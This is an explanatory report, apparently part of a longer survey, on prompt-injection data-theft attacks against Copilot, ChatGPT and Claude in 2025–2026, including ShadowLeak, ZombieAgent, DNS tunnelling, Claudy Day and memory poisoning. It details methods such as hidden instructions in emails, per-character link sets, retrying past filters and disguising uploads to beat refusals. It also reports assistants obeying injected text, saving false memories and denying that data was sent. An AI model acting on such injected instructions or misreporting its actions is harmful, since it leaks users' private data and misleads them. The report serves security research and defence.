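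In May 2026, *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Exfiltrates Files* (Willison, 2026) described a leak through emails that had no outside recipient. Copilot Cowork, an agent that carries out office tasks, could email its own user without asking for approval. These emails could contain images from outside servers, which loaded when the user opened the message. An injected instruction could use this to leak download links to the user's OneDrive files, and the links worked without a login.

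### Reprompt and SearchLeak

In 2026, the security firm Varonis published three one-click attacks on Copilot: Reprompt in January, SearchLeak in June and CoSnitch in August. They affected different products and data stores.

| | Reprompt | SearchLeak | CoSnitch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product | Consumer Copilot | Microsoft 365 Copilot's enterprise search | Consumer Copilot |
| Stored data within reach | Name, location, recently used files, what Copilot remembered about the user, past conversations | Emails, calendar, SharePoint and OneDrive files | Connected Gmail, Google Drive, calendar and OneDrive accounts, past conversations, saved memories |
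| How the data left | Copilot opened a web address | The browser loaded an image through Bing | Copilot opened a web address |
| Fixed | January 2026 | By 4 June 2026 | 18 August 2026 |

Like Reprompt, SearchLeak and CoSnitch began with a prompt contained in a link to a genuine Microsoft site. Training a model to prioritize the user's instructions over outside text would not help, because the software presented the attacker's words as the user's. Microsoft could prevent these attacks by making Copilot wait for the user to read the prompt and press Enter.

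The consumer Copilot checked the web addresses it opened and removed personal data from them. Varonis' *Reprompt* found that the check covered only the first request, so a repeated request went through unaltered. Varonis guesses that Microsoft limited the check to keep Copilot fast. The attacker's server could then send new instructions based on each answer, so the original link didn't show what data would be taken. Ars Technica's *A single click mounted a covert, multistage attack against Copilot* (2026) reported that, in the demonstration, the researchers obtained the target's name, location and details of events from the chat history.

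Varonis said in January that Reprompt did not affect business customers using Microsoft 365 Copilot. In June it published a similar attack that did. *SearchLeak* (Varonis, 2026) reports that a prompt in a link also ran in enterprise search, where the researchers had expected stronger protection. Enterprise search works with all of the employee's permissions, so the attacker could reach anything the employee could find there.

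Two more faults let the data out. Copilot's software converted any web code in an answer into harmless plain text, but only once the answer was complete. The answer appears on screen as the model writes it, so the browser had already requested the attacker's image by then. The content security policy should have blocked that request, but it allowed images from Bing, and Bing's image search would fetch a picture from any address it was given.

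SearchLeak thus used Bing to get data out, as EchoLeak had used Teams. Bing was already on the list of permitted sites that Aim published in June 2025, a year before SearchLeak became public. Tenable had also gotten data out of ChatGPT through Bing, which ChatGPT treated as a trusted site.

The researchers demonstrated SearchLeak by extracting an email's subject line. That can be enough to take over an account, because some services put login codes there. According to Varonis, fixing any one of the three faults would have stopped the attack.

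EchoLeak and SearchLeak are easy to mistake for a single flaw, partly because Microsoft gives them the same title in its records. The advisory for SearchLeak is *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), or CVE-2026-42824. Microsoft published it on 4 June 2026, after fixing the flaw, and listed the flaw as not exploited.

The advisory labels SearchLeak "Critical" but scores it at only 6.5, compared with Microsoft's 9.3 for EchoLeak. The gap exaggerates the difference between them. The National Vulnerability Database scored EchoLeak at 7.5, and its assessment matches Microsoft's assessment of SearchLeak except that SearchLeak needs a click, which lowers the score by one point. The other 1.8 points come from the wider harm that Microsoft saw in EchoLeak. Once an employee opens the link, the company's loss could be just as large.

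### A password in a connected inbox

To develop the August attack, researchers kept asking the consumer Copilot why a link could not run a prompt automatically, according to Varonis' *CoSnitch* (2026). In one of its explanations, Copilot disclosed an undocumented setting, which worked when they tried it.

A victim who opened the resulting link gave the attacker's prompt access to any account she had connected to Copilot. In one test, Copilot retrieved an email containing a plain-text password from a connected Gmail inbox. It could then send such data out by opening a web address, as it does when a user asks it to summarise a page. The attack required no flaw in Gmail, because the user had authorised Copilot to read her mail and the connector could not detect that this request came from someone else.

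Varonis also found that a web page could plant a lasting memory in Copilot when Copilot summarised the page, and that the memory remained after the user changed their password.

Sources disagree about which product was at fault. Ars Technica's *Grok exfiltrates user data when malicious instructions are encrypted* (2026) referred to "Microsoft 365 Copilot for enterprise", and Techzine's *Copilot reveals how it got hacked* also named Microsoft 365 Copilot. Varonis names Copilot Personal, the consumer version. The United Nations University (UNU) agrees with Varonis in a note that says the attack did not affect the enterprise product. The note gives the identifier as CVE-2026-24301 and the severity as 8.8. The password in the test therefore came from a Gmail account linked to a consumer chatbot, not from a company's Microsoft 365 mailbox.

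Varonis reported the flaws in December 2025 and has seen no evidence that anyone exploited them. Microsoft took about eight months to release its fixes, roughly twice as long as it took to fix EchoLeak. Varonis advises users to connect Copilot only to the services they actively use, since a prompt in a link cannot make Copilot search an inbox it has no permission to open.

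## ChatGPT's connected mailboxes and code sandbox

EchoLeak and SearchLeak stole company data through the victim's browser, which sent the data out when it loaded an image. ChatGPT opens web pages, reads connected mailboxes and runs code on OpenAI's servers, so data stolen through those tools leaves from the servers instead of the browser. Between September 2025 and September 2026, the security companies Radware and Check Point published four attacks of this kind, and OpenAI has since fixed the flaws behind all four.

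### Why an employer's monitoring misses the theft

Employers look for stolen data on the networks and devices they control. A web gateway inspects traffic between the office and the internet, software on each laptop records what its programs send, and browser policies restrict which sites a page may contact. Any of these might catch a browser requesting an image from an unfamiliar server if the request contains a customer's home address. Radware's *ShadowLeak* points out that none of them can detect a request that starts on OpenAI's servers.

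Suppose Marta connects her work mailbox to ChatGPT and asks for a summary of the week's messages. OpenAI's servers fetch the messages from the mail provider. If one message contains an injected instruction to open the attacker's web address, OpenAI's servers make that request too. Marta's laptop only sends her question and receives the summary, so her employer sees no unusual traffic. A content security policy like the one on Copilot's page would not block the request, because it only restricts browsers.

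The mail provider may have a record that ChatGPT read the mailbox, but Marta had authorised that access. Only OpenAI can see the data leave, so a customer who suspects a theft has to rely on OpenAI to look. An employer can block ChatGPT or forbid connectors, but then employees can't use it to summarise their mail.

### ShadowLeak

The ShadowLeak attack targeted Deep Research, a ChatGPT agent that OpenAI launched in February 2025. The agent spends 5 to 30 minutes reading sources on a subject and then writes a report. Users could let it read Gmail and other connected accounts as well as the web.

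The attacker sends the victim an email that looks like routine office correspondence but also contains instructions for the agent, which the attacker can hide with tiny or white text. The attack starts when the victim asks Deep Research for a report on the day's emails. In Radware's demonstration, the user wanted information about the process for a new employee. The agent read both the attacker's email and a genuine message containing an employee's name and address. It then opened a web address on the attacker's server with the employee's details written into it. The agent did not ask the user for permission or show the web request on the screen.

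In a press release, Radware called ShadowLeak the first purely server-side leak of sensitive data. That seems to overlook Schwartzman's 2024 attack, in which ChatGPT itself opened the address, although the victim first had to paste code into the chat. ShadowLeak was a zero-click attack that worked even if the victim never opened the email.

Radware's first attempts failed. The agent recognised a plain request to send out personal data as malicious, and still refused when the email presented the request as the user's own. It also treated the attacker's web address as suspicious and searched for information about it instead of opening it. The researchers made progress partly because ChatGPT displayed some of the agent's reasoning, which showed them where each attempt had failed.

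They then found that OpenAI's restrictions on suspicious addresses did not block the same request every time, so an agent that kept trying could get through. If such a check blocked 80% of attempts at random, at least one of ten attempts would succeed about 89% of the time (1 − 0.8¹⁰).

The agent also tended not to put readable personal data into a web address. Radware got around this by telling it to encode the data first, supposedly for security. According to Radware, the software that carried out the request then received only a harmless-looking string. The final attack succeeded in every test, though Radware does not say how many it ran.

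The more basic failure was that the attacker could receive the data on any server. OpenAI's url_safe check covered images that the ChatGPT app loaded, but Radware saw no comparable limit on the addresses that Deep Research could open by itself. OpenAI apparently relied on the model and some inconsistent filtering to restrict where the agent sent data.

Radware's demonstration used only Gmail and took only a name and address, but the same method could have taken other information from the mailbox. Radware expected the method to work through other connectors too, including Google Drive, Outlook, Microsoft Teams and GitHub, where an attacker could put instructions in a shared file, a calendar invitation or a chat message.

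Radware reported the flaw on 18 June 2025 through Bugcrowd, a platform that handles bug reports for OpenAI, and sent a more reliable version of the attack the next day. OpenAI fixed the flaw in early August without telling Radware, then acknowledged it and marked it resolved on 3 September. Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Fixed ChatGPT Security Flaw That Put Gmail Data at Risk* (2025) dates the fix to September, apparently because that is when OpenAI confirmed it.

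Insurance Journal also reports that the researchers had no evidence of anyone exploiting the flaw. This is only mildly reassuring, because the stolen data would have gone straight from OpenAI's servers to the attacker's, and Radware could not have seen it.

Radware suggests that companies strip hidden text from emails before an agent reads them, but it considers this a weak defence. Aim's email to Copilot shows one reason, since its instructions looked like ordinary office guidance and did not have to be invisible. Radware prefers that companies continuously check whether the agent's actions match what the user asked for. It was recruiting testers for its own product in this area at the time. An employer could monitor Deep Research this way only if OpenAI let it see what the agent was doing.

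### ZombieAgent and the ban on altering addresses

OpenAI responded to attacks like ShadowLeak by allowing ChatGPT to open web addresses only exactly as it had received them, with nothing added to the end. On 26 September 2025, 23 days after OpenAI had marked ShadowLeak as resolved, Radware reported an attack that got around the new rule, which it named ZombieAgent.

The attacker's email supplied a separate web address for each letter, each digit and the space character. ChatGPT could then spell out private information by opening these addresses one after another, while the attacker's server recorded which ones it opened. This didn't break the rule against altering addresses, because ChatGPT opened each one exactly as it appeared in the email.

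Each request goes to one of 37 addresses, so it can reveal up to log₂ 37 bits, or about 5.2. A long email would take thousands of requests, but a 16-digit card number would take only 16. To keep the characters in order, Radware prepared a separate set of addresses for each position. A block of ten letters or digits required 360 addresses. A filter could probably detect an email with hundreds of nearly identical links, but an attacker who wanted only a yes-or-no answer would need only two links.

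OpenAI should have expected this. The ban relied on the assumption that an address ChatGPT has not changed carries no private data, which Schwartzman's attack had disproved in 2024.

ZombieAgent could take data from connected services such as Gmail, Outlook, Google Drive and GitHub, and from the user's chat history and saved memories. The victim only had to ask ChatGPT to do something with Gmail. In another version, the malicious instructions were in a file the victim shared with ChatGPT. Radware calls that version "one-click", but sharing a document with a chatbot is as ordinary as asking it about email.

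### A lasting instruction and a list of new victims

OpenAI had tried to keep connectors and memory apart. Once ChatGPT had used a connector in a chat, it could not use memory in that chat, so a malicious email could not plant a memory. ChatGPT also would not open an attacker's web address that it had found in a memory. These rules should have prevented a connected mailbox from causing a lasting infection like SpAIware.

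Radware got around OpenAI's rules with an uploaded file. The ban on using memory after a connector did not apply, because the file came from the user rather than through a connector. The file planted a memory that told ChatGPT to find a particular email from the attacker whenever the user wrote a message, and to follow the instructions in that email. ChatGPT could do this because it was still allowed to use a connector after memory. The memory contained no web address for OpenAI's other rule to block, since the addresses were in the email.

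From then on, ChatGPT carried out the attacker's task before answering each message, even in a new chat. An attacker could presumably change the task by sending another email, much as Rehberger had done by editing a web page. The file also planted a second memory with an instruction to save any sensitive information the user shared, which gave the attacker more to steal later.

Radware showed that an attacker with access to ChatGPT's memory could do harm without stealing data. Radware altered a user's stored medical history, which led ChatGPT to give misleading and potentially harmful medical advice.

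The attack could also spread. In this version, the email told ChatGPT to collect addresses from the victim's inbox and send them to the attacker's server, which automatically sent the same email to each address. Any recipient who had connected a mailbox and asked ChatGPT about it could then expose more addresses. Since employees get many of their emails from colleagues, one email might be enough to spread the attack through a whole organisation.

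The attacker's server, not ChatGPT, sent these new emails, so a company's spam filter had a chance to stop them, even though the company could not see the addresses being stolen. The attack would also have stopped at any recipient who did not use ChatGPT with email.

Bugcrowd reproduced ZombieAgent on 30 September 2025, but OpenAI did not fix it until 16 December, 81 days after Radware first reported it. Connectors left their testing phase that month, according to TechRadar's *This 'ZombieAgent' zero click vulnerability allows for silent account takeover*. Radware published its findings on 8 January 2026, as Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Attack Lets ChatGPT User Steal Data* reports.

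Radware gives the date of the fix but does not describe it. The public-index check that OpenAI explained later in January would catch addresses an attacker had just invented, but not ones already in the index.

### A way out through domain-name lookups

ChatGPT can also write and run code, for example to analyse a spreadsheet. It runs the code in a sandbox, a closed environment meant to limit what the code can affect. The sandbox consists of small, separate computing environments called containers, which OpenAI creates as users need them. OpenAI blocked these containers from connecting to the internet because code that can read a user's files could otherwise send them anywhere.

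Check Point Research's *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* (2026) describes a path that OpenAI had left open. Before a computer contacts a website, it has to look up the numeric address for the site's name. It sends the name to a lookup server, which passes the request on until it reaches a server responsible for that domain. An attacker who runs that server sees the full name, including any text placed in front of the domain.

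A container could not connect to the attacker's server, but it could still look up the server's IP address through the Domain Name System (DNS). The stolen text went out in small pieces inside these lookups, and the attacker reassembled it. Security specialists call this DNS tunnelling and knew about it long before ChatGPT.

OpenAI's other protections failed because they depended on the mistaken assumption that the sandbox had no way to send data out. When a custom version of ChatGPT uses the official feature for sending data to an outside service, the user sees the data and its destination and can refuse. Code running in the sandbox triggered no such request for approval. According to Check Point, the model also assumed that the sandbox could not send data out, so it did not treat the lookups as a transfer it should resist.

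The victim had to paste the attacker's prompt into a chat or use a custom GPT, a version of ChatGPT set up by someone else. Many websites and forums share prompts that supposedly improve ChatGPT's answers, and Check Point suggests that an attacker could advertise a malicious prompt as a way to get paid features for free. People expecting such a trick may not be surprised by a long block of text they do not understand. The attacker could also hide the instructions in a custom GPT's configuration, so the victim only had to start chatting. People who build custom GPTs are not supposed to be able to see their users' conversations.

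After the malicious prompt, every new message could leak. The attacker could collect what the user typed, text from uploaded files, or ChatGPT's own conclusions. A short conclusion can be more useful to the attacker than the document it is based on, and it is easier to send through a channel that carries little data.

Check Point demonstrated this with a custom GPT that acted as a personal doctor. The user uploaded a PDF of lab results, described symptoms and received an assessment. Check Point's server also received the assessment, along with the patient's name from the PDF. When the user asked whether ChatGPT had sent the data anywhere, it replied that it had not and that the file was in a secure internal location. Users evidently cannot detect a leak by asking the chatbot.

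Replies to the lookups can also carry data, and Check Point used them to send commands to the container and run them there. The commands did not pass through the model, so its safety training could not stop them, and their results never appeared in the chat.

OpenAI told Check Point that it had already found the underlying problem itself. OpenAI finished deploying the fix on 20 February 2026, and Check Point published its account on 30 March.

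Eli Smadja, Check Point's head of research, told The Hacker News (2026) that people should not "assume AI tools are secure by default". The Hacker News concluded that organisations need their own security layer. Such a layer might have caught an employee pasting a suspicious prompt into ChatGPT, but it would have had little to inspect if the instructions were already inside a custom GPT. It could not have detected the lookups, because they came from OpenAI's servers.

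### A software store that different accounts could write to

Check Point published its next finding on 8 September 2026. OffSeq's *The Shared Clipboard Inside the Sandbox* (2026), a catalogue entry on Check Point's report of that name, describes a hidden channel between the containers of different ChatGPT accounts that requires no outside connection.

The code that ChatGPT runs often needs extra software packages, which programmers normally download from the internet. OpenAI supplied them from an internal store that ran on JFrog Artifactory, so containers could install software without internet access. OpenAI also prevented containers belonging to different accounts from contacting each other.

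The containers only needed to download packages, but their credentials also let them attach text to items in the store and read text already there (Divya, 2026, *ChatGPT Flaw Could Let Attackers Steal Gmail Data Across User Accounts*). Check Point attached some text from one account's container and read it moments later from another account's. Check Point could also split larger amounts of data into several pieces. TechRadar's *A worrying ChatGPT bug let strangers read Gmail messages* quotes Check Point's description of the store as a "shared clipboard".

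An attacker could leave a command in the store, and the victim's ChatGPT would collect it, run it and put the result back. The attacker would then retrieve the result from an ordinary ChatGPT account. Any two programs that can write to the same place can use it to exchange messages, but OpenAI had assumed that containers were isolated if they couldn't reach the internet or each other.

This also shows a limit of defences that check outgoing web addresses. ShadowLeak and ZombieAgent both had to request an address on the attacker's server, so a strict enough check could have stopped them. Here the stolen data went from one customer's session to another's inside OpenAI's own systems, so the attacker needed no server and there was no outside address to check.

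According to eSecurity Planet's *ChatGPT Flaw Let Attackers Secretly Hijack a Victim’s AI Session* (2026), the instruction to check the store could arrive in a prompt the victim pasted, a shared conversation the victim opened, or a custom GPT. The victim then only had to send one ordinary message, which ChatGPT answered normally while also carrying out the hidden task.

In Check Point's demonstration, the victim had connected Gmail to ChatGPT and asked an unrelated question. ChatGPT read the victim's email and passed data from it to the attacker. The attack could reach any data available to the session, which might include uploaded files, chat history, Google Drive, Microsoft Teams and GitHub. Unlike the lookup attack, which took information that came up in one conversation, this one used the victim's permissions to fetch stored data that the conversation had not involved.

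Check Point calls such an AI assistant a "coerced insider" because an attacker persuades it to misuse its legitimate access. The attack needed both persuasion and a vulnerability, although TechRadar takes the term to mean that it relied on persuasion alone. Without the writable store, a persuaded model could still have read the victim's mail, but it would have needed another way to get the mail to the attacker.

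OpenAI has acknowledged that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully solved", as eSecurity Planet notes. A sandbox therefore has to keep the data from leaking even when the model obeys an attacker. OpenAI could have prevented the exchange here by permitting the containers only to download packages.

OpenAI confirmed that it had taken the store out of service, and the channel no longer worked by the time Check Point finished its report. According to medianet's *Sicherheitslücke in ChatGPT entdeckt* (2026), Check Point says the weakness originated in the same internal service as the later compromise of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Check Point also says it demonstrated the weakness before the activity that led to that compromise.

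Removing the store closed only that route. In November 2026, The Hacker News' *Researchers Bypass ChatGPT Lockdown Mode to Exfiltrate Chats Without User Interaction* reported that researchers had used a different flaw, since patched, to extract chat data despite ChatGPT's stricter Lockdown Mode.

The only visible sign of the Gmail theft was a small label, "Talked to Gmail", which appeared after ChatGPT had read the mail. eSecurity Planet recommends OpenAI's "Always ask" setting, which makes ChatGPT request approval before a connected app performs an action. If the setting covers reading as well as sending, a request to open Gmail during a question about something else should make a user suspicious. The setting would be much less useful against ShadowLeak or ZombieAgent, because their victims had asked ChatGPT to read their mail and would have had good reason to approve the request.

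## Claude: past conversations and a restricted browsing tool

OpenAI's rules on web addresses failed several times because ChatGPT could send out data by choosing among addresses the rules permitted. Anthropic gave Claude's browsing tool a similar rule in 2025. In July 2026, the developer Ayush Paul showed that this rule had the same weakness and used it to extract what Claude remembered about him.

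### What Claude remembers

*The Memory Heist* (Paul, 2026) describes Claude's memory as having two parts. The first is a summary a few paragraphs long, which Anthropic's software writes once a day from the user's recent conversations and adds to every conversation. The second is a search tool that covers all the user's past conversations.

An attacker can get different things from the summary and the search. If Marta has used Claude for a year, the summary may contain her name, her job and her house move. A question she asked last March about her medicine may be too old for the summary, but the search can still find it.

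When Anthropic introduced memory in 2025, Claude could recall past conversations only by searching them. Willison welcomed this because each search appeared in the chat, so users could see when Claude consulted their old conversations. Claude can use information in the daily summary without a search, so users no longer see when it does.

Paul considers the memory system itself secure. He thinks the danger comes from combining it with a web browsing tool, because together they meet all three conditions for theft.

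### Which addresses Claude could open

Claude's browsing tool fetches the text of a page and cannot submit forms. A web address can carry data by itself, however, so Anthropic also limited the addresses that the tool would accept. Claude could open an address only if it came from one of three sources:

  - the user's own message
  - the results of Claude's web search tool
  - a link on a page that Claude had already opened

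The software enforced this rule, so it held even if the model obeyed an attacker. When Paul asked Claude to open an address that was on his server and ended with his name, the request failed.

Willison (2025), in *Claude API*, examined the rule when Anthropic released the tool to developers. He had hoped the tool would accept only addresses from the user. The rule was looser than that, but he thought its ban on addresses composed by Claude gave good protection. After trying the tool in the consumer app, he concluded that attackers could not use it to extract data.

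*Web fetch tool*, Anthropic's guide for developers, warned of "residual risk" and advised using the tool only in trusted environments or with data that was not sensitive. Anthropic nevertheless gave the tool to a model in its own consumer app that could search all of a user's past chats.

Claude needed the third source of addresses for ordinary browsing. For example, someone who asks about a shop's refund policy may want Claude to open the home page and follow the link to the terms. But on an attacker's website, the attacker chooses which links Claude finds.

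### Spelling out a name with links

Paul built a site whose home page had a link for each letter of the alphabet and one for a hyphen. Each link led to a page with 27 more links, whose addresses each added one character to that page's address. Claude spelled out Paul's name by following the links, and his server recorded each request. Claude composed none of the addresses, so every request complied with the rule.

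A choice among 27 links conveys at most log₂ 27 bits, or about 4.75. אִם יִרְצֶה הַשֵּׁם's *The Read-Only Lie*, a commentary on the attack, estimates that the whole theft took around 30 requests and conveyed about 143 bits. At one character per request, copying a long conversation would take thousands of requests. The method therefore suits an attacker who wants a few valuable facts, which Claude can pick out.

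ZombieAgent had sent data out of ChatGPT in a similar way, but Radware had to prepare every address in advance. Paul's server created its pages as Claude requested them, and each address contained the earlier letters in the right order. OpenAI's check against an index of public pages would probably have blocked the attack, because most of those pages did not exist until Claude requested them.

Paul also had to get Claude to follow the links. Simple injections worked unreliably, and Claude treated a story about a loyalty scheme as suspicious. He finally disguised the site as a coffee shop's, behind a fake security check from Cloudflare, a company whose real checks appear on many websites. The check contained instructions for AI assistants to identify the person they were working for.

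The site served the trap only to visitors that identified themselves as Claude, so a user who opened it in a browser to check it would have seen nothing wrong. Claude's reply also looked ordinary, but by the time it finished, Paul's server had his full name, employer and home town.

A home town is a common answer to a security question. According to *The Read-Only Lie*, Paul had never told Claude where he grew up, but Claude inferred it from the name of a school hackathon. If so, users cannot protect a fact just by never mentioning it, because an attacker can have the model infer it from other things they have said.

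### The fix and the refused bounty

Willison (2026) reports in *How I tricked Claude into leaking your deepest, darkest secrets* that Anthropic fixed the vulnerability by removing the third source of addresses. Claude can no longer follow a link from a page it has opened. It can open the linked page only if it finds that page through a web search or the user pastes in the address.

Anthropic paid Paul no bounty, saying it had already identified the problem internally. Bounty programmes often pay only for flaws the company does not yet know about, so the refusal may well have followed the rules. But Anthropic's explanation also suggests that it left link-following on, at least briefly, after learning that it could leak data.

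*The Read-Only Lie* proposes less drastic fixes. One is to let Claude follow links only on sites the user has named in the conversation. This would keep some of the convenience but would not protect someone who had asked Claude to look at the coffee shop's site. Another is to watch for a series of requests in which each address is one character longer than the last. An attacker could presumably avoid that pattern by giving the pages unrelated names.

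Anthropic's fix does not depend on recognising an attack, but it still lets Claude choose among some addresses. In principle, an attacker could adapt Tenable's trick of using one indexed page per letter, but would first have to get those pages into Claude's search results.

### Uploading a conversation to the attacker's account

Paul's method could send only a little data, but another researcher had already found a way to send much more. Like ChatGPT, Claude can run code in a sandbox. In 2025, Anthropic let this sandbox contact a short list of internet domains, mostly so it could download software packages. The list also included Anthropic's service for developers, which can store files.

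Embrace The Red's *Claude Pirate* describes how Johann Rehberger used that service in October 2025. The victim asked Claude to summarise a document that contained hidden instructions. Claude looked up the victim's latest conversation, saved it as a file and uploaded the file to Anthropic. The instructions supplied the attacker's access key, so the file went into the attacker's account.

The sandbox checked only where the data was going. Anthropic had assumed its own service was a safe destination, but anyone can open an account there. OpenAI had made the same mistake with windows.net.

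According to the documentation at the time, a single upload could hold 30 megabytes. That is more than a million times the data Paul later extracted with links, and easily enough for a complete conversation.

The attack worked on Rehberger's first try, but Claude then refused repeatedly, partly because the access key looked suspicious. He eventually got past the refusals by surrounding the malicious code with harmless code.

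Rehberger reported the flaw on 25 October. An hour later, Anthropic closed the report as out of scope and called the flaw a model safety issue, much as OpenAI had done with his report on planted memories. He objected: "Safety protects you from accidents. Security protects you from adversaries." The argument for calling this a security flaw was even stronger than in the OpenAI case, because private data had left the system. On 30 October, Anthropic confirmed that such reports were in scope and that it had closed this one by mistake.

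Anthropic's documentation already warned that someone could trick Claude into sending out private data, and it advised users to watch Claude and stop it if it did anything unexpected. That is a lot to expect of someone who only wanted a summary, and the sandbox's default setting, "Package managers only", gave users little reason to worry.

### The same flaw in Cowork

In January 2026, Anthropic released Claude Cowork, an agent that works on files in a folder on the user's computer. Two days later, PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* showed that the upload attack also worked on Cowork. In the demonstration, Cowork sent an attacker a loan document containing financial figures and partial Social Security numbers without asking the user for approval. PromptArmor said that Anthropic had acknowledged the flaw Rehberger found but had not fixed it.

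The demonstration used Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models. In a different scenario, PromptArmor also got Opus 4.5 to upload customer records, although that model is more capable and more resistant to injection.

By May 2026, Anthropic had fixed the flaw in Cowork. As Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* explains, Cowork now inspects requests to Anthropic's service and allows only those with the current session's credentials, so an upload with an attacker's key fails. Rehberger had recommended a similar fix in October, in which the sandbox would communicate only with the logged-in user's account.

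Anthropic concluded that allowing a domain means allowing everything people can do there. The same applies to Microsoft 365 Copilot, where EchoLeak and SearchLeak extracted data through Teams and Bing.

### Claudy Day

In March 2026, the security company Oasis Security published an attack that used the same upload against the ordinary Claude chat. Luz (2026) calls it Claudy Day in *Three Vulnerabilities, One Click*. The attack began with a prepared link and needed no connectors.

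A link to Claude can open a new chat with a question already typed in the message box. The question is not sent until the user presses Enter. Luz found that text hidden in certain web code did not appear in the box but still reached Claude. A victim could therefore read a harmless question, press Enter and also send the attacker's instructions. The hidden text became visible in the chat afterwards, when Claude might already have acted on it.

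Waiting for the user to press Enter would have stopped Reprompt and SearchLeak, but Claudy Day shows that this is not enough unless the user can see everything they are about to send.

Luz also found a way to make the link look trustworthy. Anthropic's claude.com site forwarded visitors to any address included in a link. Google checks that the site shown in an ad matches the domain of its link, so an attacker could buy an ad that displayed claude.com and led to the prepared chat. Advertisers can also target people by email address, so an attacker could choose the victims.

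Once the victim pressed Enter, the hidden instructions could make Claude summarise their past conversations, find one on a particular subject or identify sensitive information on its own. In the demonstration, Claude found an earlier message about health, wrote it to a file and uploaded it to the attacker's account.

Luz first considered two other ways to get the data out. The browsing tool failed because Claude refused suspicious addresses and could not use the tool until the second message. Sending the data to Claude as a prompt under the attacker's key also failed, because Anthropic does not show account holders the prompts sent with their keys. Uploaded files lack this protection because they are meant to be available to the account holder later.

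Anthropic fixed the hidden-text flaw before Oasis published the attack. It was still fixing the other two flaws, the upload and the forwarding links, according to *Claudy Day* (Luz, 2026), a summary that Oasis updated on 27 May.

Oasis later found that Claude's desktop app had removed the remaining safeguard. Oasis Security's *Hijacking Claude Desktop Through the claude:// URL Scheme* describes a link that opened the app and sent the attacker's prompt without waiting for the user to press Enter. The app shortened long messages on screen, so the attacker could put an innocent request at the top and hide the rest. After a single click, Claude could upload a past conversation as before.

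Anthropic fixed this in version 1.1.2321 of the app, which waits for the user to send the prompt. It also fixed the forwarding links. Oasis reported no fix for the upload itself, and Anthropic's description of its new check covers Cowork, so it is unclear whether ordinary Claude chats have the same protection.

### When the model notices but obeys anyway

Claude's resistance to suspicious requests made all of these attacks harder. Paul needed a believable story, and Rehberger and Luz had to disguise the upload. Rehberger's April 2026 test of Claude Opus 4.7 shows how far users can rely on that resistance.

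Embrace The Red's *Breaking Opus 4.7 with ChatGPT (Hacking Claude's Memory)* describes the test. Rehberger had ChatGPT create an image containing a puzzle whose solution contained false information about the user. He opened a new Claude account, so that old conversations would not affect the result, and asked Claude to analyse the image. He did this ten times.

Claude stored false memories in five of the ten runs. In the example he shows, it recorded that the user was a 43-year-old NASA astronaut called Neo who liked ice cream and cookies. Yet in all ten runs, Claude either identified a possible prompt injection or questioned whether it should save the information.

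With five successes in only ten runs, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 20% to 80%. More importantly, Claude noticed something wrong in all ten runs, including the five where the attack succeeded. Better detection would not have helped much in this test, because Claude still saved the memories in those five.

Anthropic could have the software disable the memory tool whenever Claude raises a concern, which would have blocked all the false memories saved in this test. A stricter rule would lock the tool whenever outside content entered the chat, which is what Rehberger at first thought OpenAI had done in 2024. Claude would then have to ask Marta before saving a date from her removal contract, but a stranger's document could not change the memories stored about her unless she agreed.

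Rehberger found it harder to plant lasting instructions in Claude like those he had used in SpAIware. Anthropic's system prompt told Claude never to store commands word for word, and he wondered whether his earlier research had led to the rule. However, the rule works only if Claude follows it, and false facts can do harm without containing commands, as Radware had shown by altering a user's medical history in ChatGPT.

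Anthropic reports that on a benchmark of prompt-injection attacks, about 0.1% of single attempts succeeded against Opus 4.7, rising to 5 or 6% when an attacker could adapt over 100 attempts. These figures don't necessarily conflict with Rehberger's result, because a benchmark includes many attacks that hardly ever work, while he repeated one that he had designed to exploit a known weakness. A real attacker can likewise test different images on his own account and send victims only the best one.

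Claude seems to resist memory planting better than some rivals. In *Hidden in Memory*, Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) used a reusable attack text to plant false memories through documents such as news articles and legal filings. GPT-5.5 saved up to 99.8% of them. Claude Sonnet 4.6 saved 15 of 200 (7.5%) in the part of the test where the false memories were meant to influence the assistant's later actions.

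The researchers also found that when the software retrieved a false memory in a later conversation, the models took the action the attacker wanted in 60 to 89% of cases. By then the hostile document was gone, and the model had only a note that looked like a fact about its user. A model therefore has the best chance of detecting the attack before it saves the memory.

Reasoning before answering does not necessarily help either. Rehberger points out that in Anthropic's own tests, versions of Opus that reason first are more susceptible to prompt injection than versions that do not. He had seen the same in his own work, where puzzles were a good way to mislead reasoning models.

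An attack can be hard to detect when the malicious instructions come from the user. In February 2026, an Anthropic researcher testing the company's own staff persuaded an employee to paste a prompt into Claude Code, its coding agent. Among ordinary setup steps, the prompt asked Claude to send login credentials to an outside server. Claude did so in 24 of 25 attempts. Anthropic's safeguards compare Claude's actions with what the user wants, and because the request came from the user, they had no mismatch to detect. Claudy Day exploited the same problem by putting the attacker's words into the user's message.

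Anthropic concludes that defences in the model will never be fully effective, so limits on what the agent can reach and where it can send data must still work when the model fails. Preventing the theft of conversations therefore requires checks such as the one in Cowork, which rejects an attacker's key whether or not Claude detects the attack.

Such checks protect less against false memories, because planting one does not require sending anything out. Rehberger had reported the memory problem in March 2026, and Anthropic closed the report as a safety issue. The company encouraged him to send it to a separate address for flaws in its models, but he received no reply. In May, Anthropic listed memory poisoning as a growing risk and said that good classifiers would need to check for it at the start of a session.

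Rehberger's next published attack tried to make a later model, Opus 5, run code rather than save memories. *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (Willison, 2026) gives the attack's reported success rate as 80%.

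## How often the attacks work, and whether criminals use them

Rehberger's five successes in ten runs against Opus 4.7 came from a single attack designed around a known weakness. To estimate how often prompt injection works more generally, researchers have to try many attacks on many tasks. They report success rates from zero to above 90%, largely because they count different things.

### The AgentDojo banking study

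Alizadeh, Samei and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Prompt Injection Attacks Can Leak Personal Data Observed by LLM Agents*, tested how readily an AI agent leaks personal data it sees during a task. They used AgentDojo, a public collection of simulated tasks for testing agents under attack. In its banking section, a fictitious customer asks an agent to do 16 tasks, such as paying a bill, adjusting the rent after a landlord's notice or adding up a month's spending. The attacker can plant text in the material the agent reads but cannot change the customer's request or the system prompt.

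AgentDojo's existing tests of data theft covered only data in sources that the attacker controlled. Alizadeh and colleagues went after anything the agent had seen during its task, which is closer to the reachable data at stake in ChatGPT or Copilot. Their planted text posed as a message from the customer and asked the agent to email one of four sets of details to an outside address:

  - her account balance and address
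  - her account balance and password
  - her account balance, password and address
  - her password alone
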